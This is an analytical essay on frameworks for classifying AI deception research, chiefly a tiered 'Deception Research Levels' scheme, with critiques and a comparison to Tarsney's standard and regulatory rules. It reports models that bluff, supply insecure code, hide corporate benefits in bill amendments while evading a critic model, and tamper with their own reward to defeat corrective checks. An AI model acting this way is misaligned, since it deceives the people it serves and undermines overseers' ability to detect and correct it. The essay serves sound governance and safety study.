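| System | Principles | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Vulnerability | Level |
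|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cicero, the Diplomacy player | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A model trained to supply insecure code without warning the user | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A model that hides corporate benefits in amendments to real US bills | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Cicero and the insecure-code model both have an average score of 2, but the insecure-code model goes up a level because misusing it would violate three principles. Starace and colleagues want a single serious danger to count in full, however mild the other scores are.

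Each level adds safeguards to those of the levels below it. Level 1 requires ordinary research ethics, including consent where it applies. Level 2 also restricts access to the code and limits what researchers publish. At level 3, anyone who builds a deceptive ability must also develop ways to detect and counter it. Level 4 also requires notifying a regulator, undergoing outside security audits and removing critical details from publications.

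The levels largely reflect how well a deception would work outside an artificial setting. Solly bluffed at an elite level, apparently more often than people did with one kind of bid, but it works only with legal bids, a fixed set of players and a rule for checking claims. Cicero writes ordinary English, so others could reuse its method, although the program itself works only in Diplomacy. The lobbying model already worked with real bills and companies, and it rewrote its amendments until a critic model was less able to identify who would benefit.

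The other level 4 example doesn't fit the pattern as well, because it involved a model that learned to tamper with its own reward in a laboratory. It was rated level 4 on grounds of reversibility, because the model had learned to interfere with the checks that might have corrected it.

### Does the scheme really ignore intent?

Starace and colleagues say they classify research by what it could enable rather than by what the researcher intends. For example, the lobbying project's developers had a respectable aim, to understand how models mislead without lying, but the project is still in the top level because a dishonest lobbyist could use the method as published.

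Other parts of the scheme do depend on purpose. A mechanism belongs in level 4 if someone designed or optimised it to evade detection. The insecure-code model is in level 3 partly because it has no beneficial purpose. Purpose matters most before a project starts. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would not have flagged Cicero in advance, because its developers neither wanted nor expected it to deceive.

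The scores also mix up the experiment with its possible misuse. Solly gets the lowest score for vulnerability partly because its opponents are informed and willing players. But this dimension is supposed to measure who would suffer if someone misused the mechanism, and a fraudster's targets wouldn't have agreed to play. The score is probably right anyway, since it is hard to see how anyone could defraud people with a program that bids on hidden digits. Cicero's level could change depending on whether the program or its method is scored. Starace and colleagues give Cicero a 2 for severity because the trained program can only play Diplomacy, though they concede that using the method to trick people outside the game could do substantially more harm.

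Two of the researchers did the scoring themselves, and each found that they had been relying on an extra, unwritten criterion, which one called "transferability" and the other "probability of real-world harm". They now recommend using it for borderline cases. The scores would be more convincing if outside scorers, working separately, gave the same projects the same levels.

### Persuaders who act as though they are right

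Starace and colleagues limit the scheme to deception and exclude persuasion. In their account, a system persuades if it acts as though its claim were true and deceives if it does not. They argue that this boundary is clear for software because developers decide what a program treats as true.

That makes the boundary easy to get around. Suppose a company builds two chatbots to sell a worthless diabetes cure. The first chatbot's database lists the cure as useless, but the chatbot tells customers it works. The second chatbot's database lists the cure as effective, so it makes the same claim and recommends and doses the cure accordingly. The scheme covers the first chatbot and might give it a high level. The second acts as though the claim were true, so it counts as a persuader and gets no level, although its customers are just as badly off.

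The developer seems to be the deceiver in the second case, but that doesn't help a scheme meant to classify the mechanism regardless of the people behind it. The boundary is even harder to draw for a language model, which has no single entry recording what it treats as true.

The scheme also excludes manipulation that uses accurate claims. A chatbot can keep a lonely user talking by sending sulky messages, or frighten a parent with true accident statistics, without making anyone believe something false. As a result, a program that plays Liar's Poker gets a level, but an experiment in training a model to exploit loneliness might not. The exclusion does keep honest teaching and campaigning out of a scheme meant for dangerous research, but a better entry test would admit manipulation as well as deception and use the five scores to identify the harmless cases.

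### A stricter standard for AI than for people

The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a different approach in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judging a statement by its effect on the person who receives it. Responding to concern that AI could deceive on an unprecedented scale, he argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other. He considers a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly when they have the relevant facts and time to think. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions.

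This definition covers both diabetes chatbots, because a customer who knew the evidence would not believe either of them. It also covers the true but misleading remarks about the flag on the Moon. If the user would, on reflection, rather have logged off, it covers the sulking chatbot too. Applying the definition does not require establishing what the model believes or intends.

A drawback of this definition is that it also counts innocent mistakes as deception. A model that gives a passenger the wrong train time has led her away from what she would believe if she saw the timetable. It seems harsh to call that deception, though perhaps less so for a machine, which has no feelings to hurt and whose developer can correct the fault for millions of users at once. The definition also depends on judging what someone would believe after reflection, which is easy for train times but much harder for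 views on high-speed rail.

Tarsney proposes "extreme transparency" about AI-generated content, and defensive systems that add context to what an AI writes. A transparency rule might require the car dealer to show customers the instructions it gave its chatbot. If the chatbot mentions new brakes, a defensive system might add that the seller has not mentioned the gearbox. Tarsney thinks defensive systems could offer some protection even against more powerful AI agents with goals of their own, provided the systems are not agents themselves.

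A stricter standard would rule out invented quotes but still let an AI agent shade its offers to experienced bargainers, because a supplier who correctly discounts a low offer ends up with an accurate belief. People who negotiate through AI may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than it seems, even though a human lawyer is allowed to bluff about a client's limit. The standard would restrict agents most when they bargain with inexperienced people, who don't know how much to discount.

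### Which sense of "harmful by default" each rule assumes

Of the three senses of "harmful by default" (mostly harmful in use, wrong unless justified, and offence-skewed), the rules assume the following:

| Rule | What it classifies | Sense it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules on persuasion | Use | Wrong, for particular uses such as political manipulation |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Ability, judged by its effect | Close to offence-skewed, but only above a certain level |
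| AI Act, Article 5 | Use and its effect | Wrong, if the use distorts a decision and does significant harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Ability, judged by its possible effect on a large scale | None in advance; developers must assess the risk |
| Deception Research Levels | Research | Offence-skewed from level 3 upwards |
| Tarsney's standard | The effect of each statement | Wrong, with a stricter standard for AI than for people |

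Google DeepMind's threshold is close to the strategic sense but doesn't match it, because it counts the harm a model adds without subtracting what defenders gain from the same model. The research levels deal with defence more directly, since from level 3 researchers must produce a means of detection along with the deception. This requirement makes sense if the deception would otherwise give attackers an advantage. Article 5 is stricter than an ordinary moral presumption in one respect, because a company cannot use a good purpose to defend a practice that meets every element of the prohibition.

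None of the rules described here assumes that most use of the ability is harmful. OpenAI's misuse investigations could provide some of the records needed to test whether most use is harmful, but they cover only users of its products.
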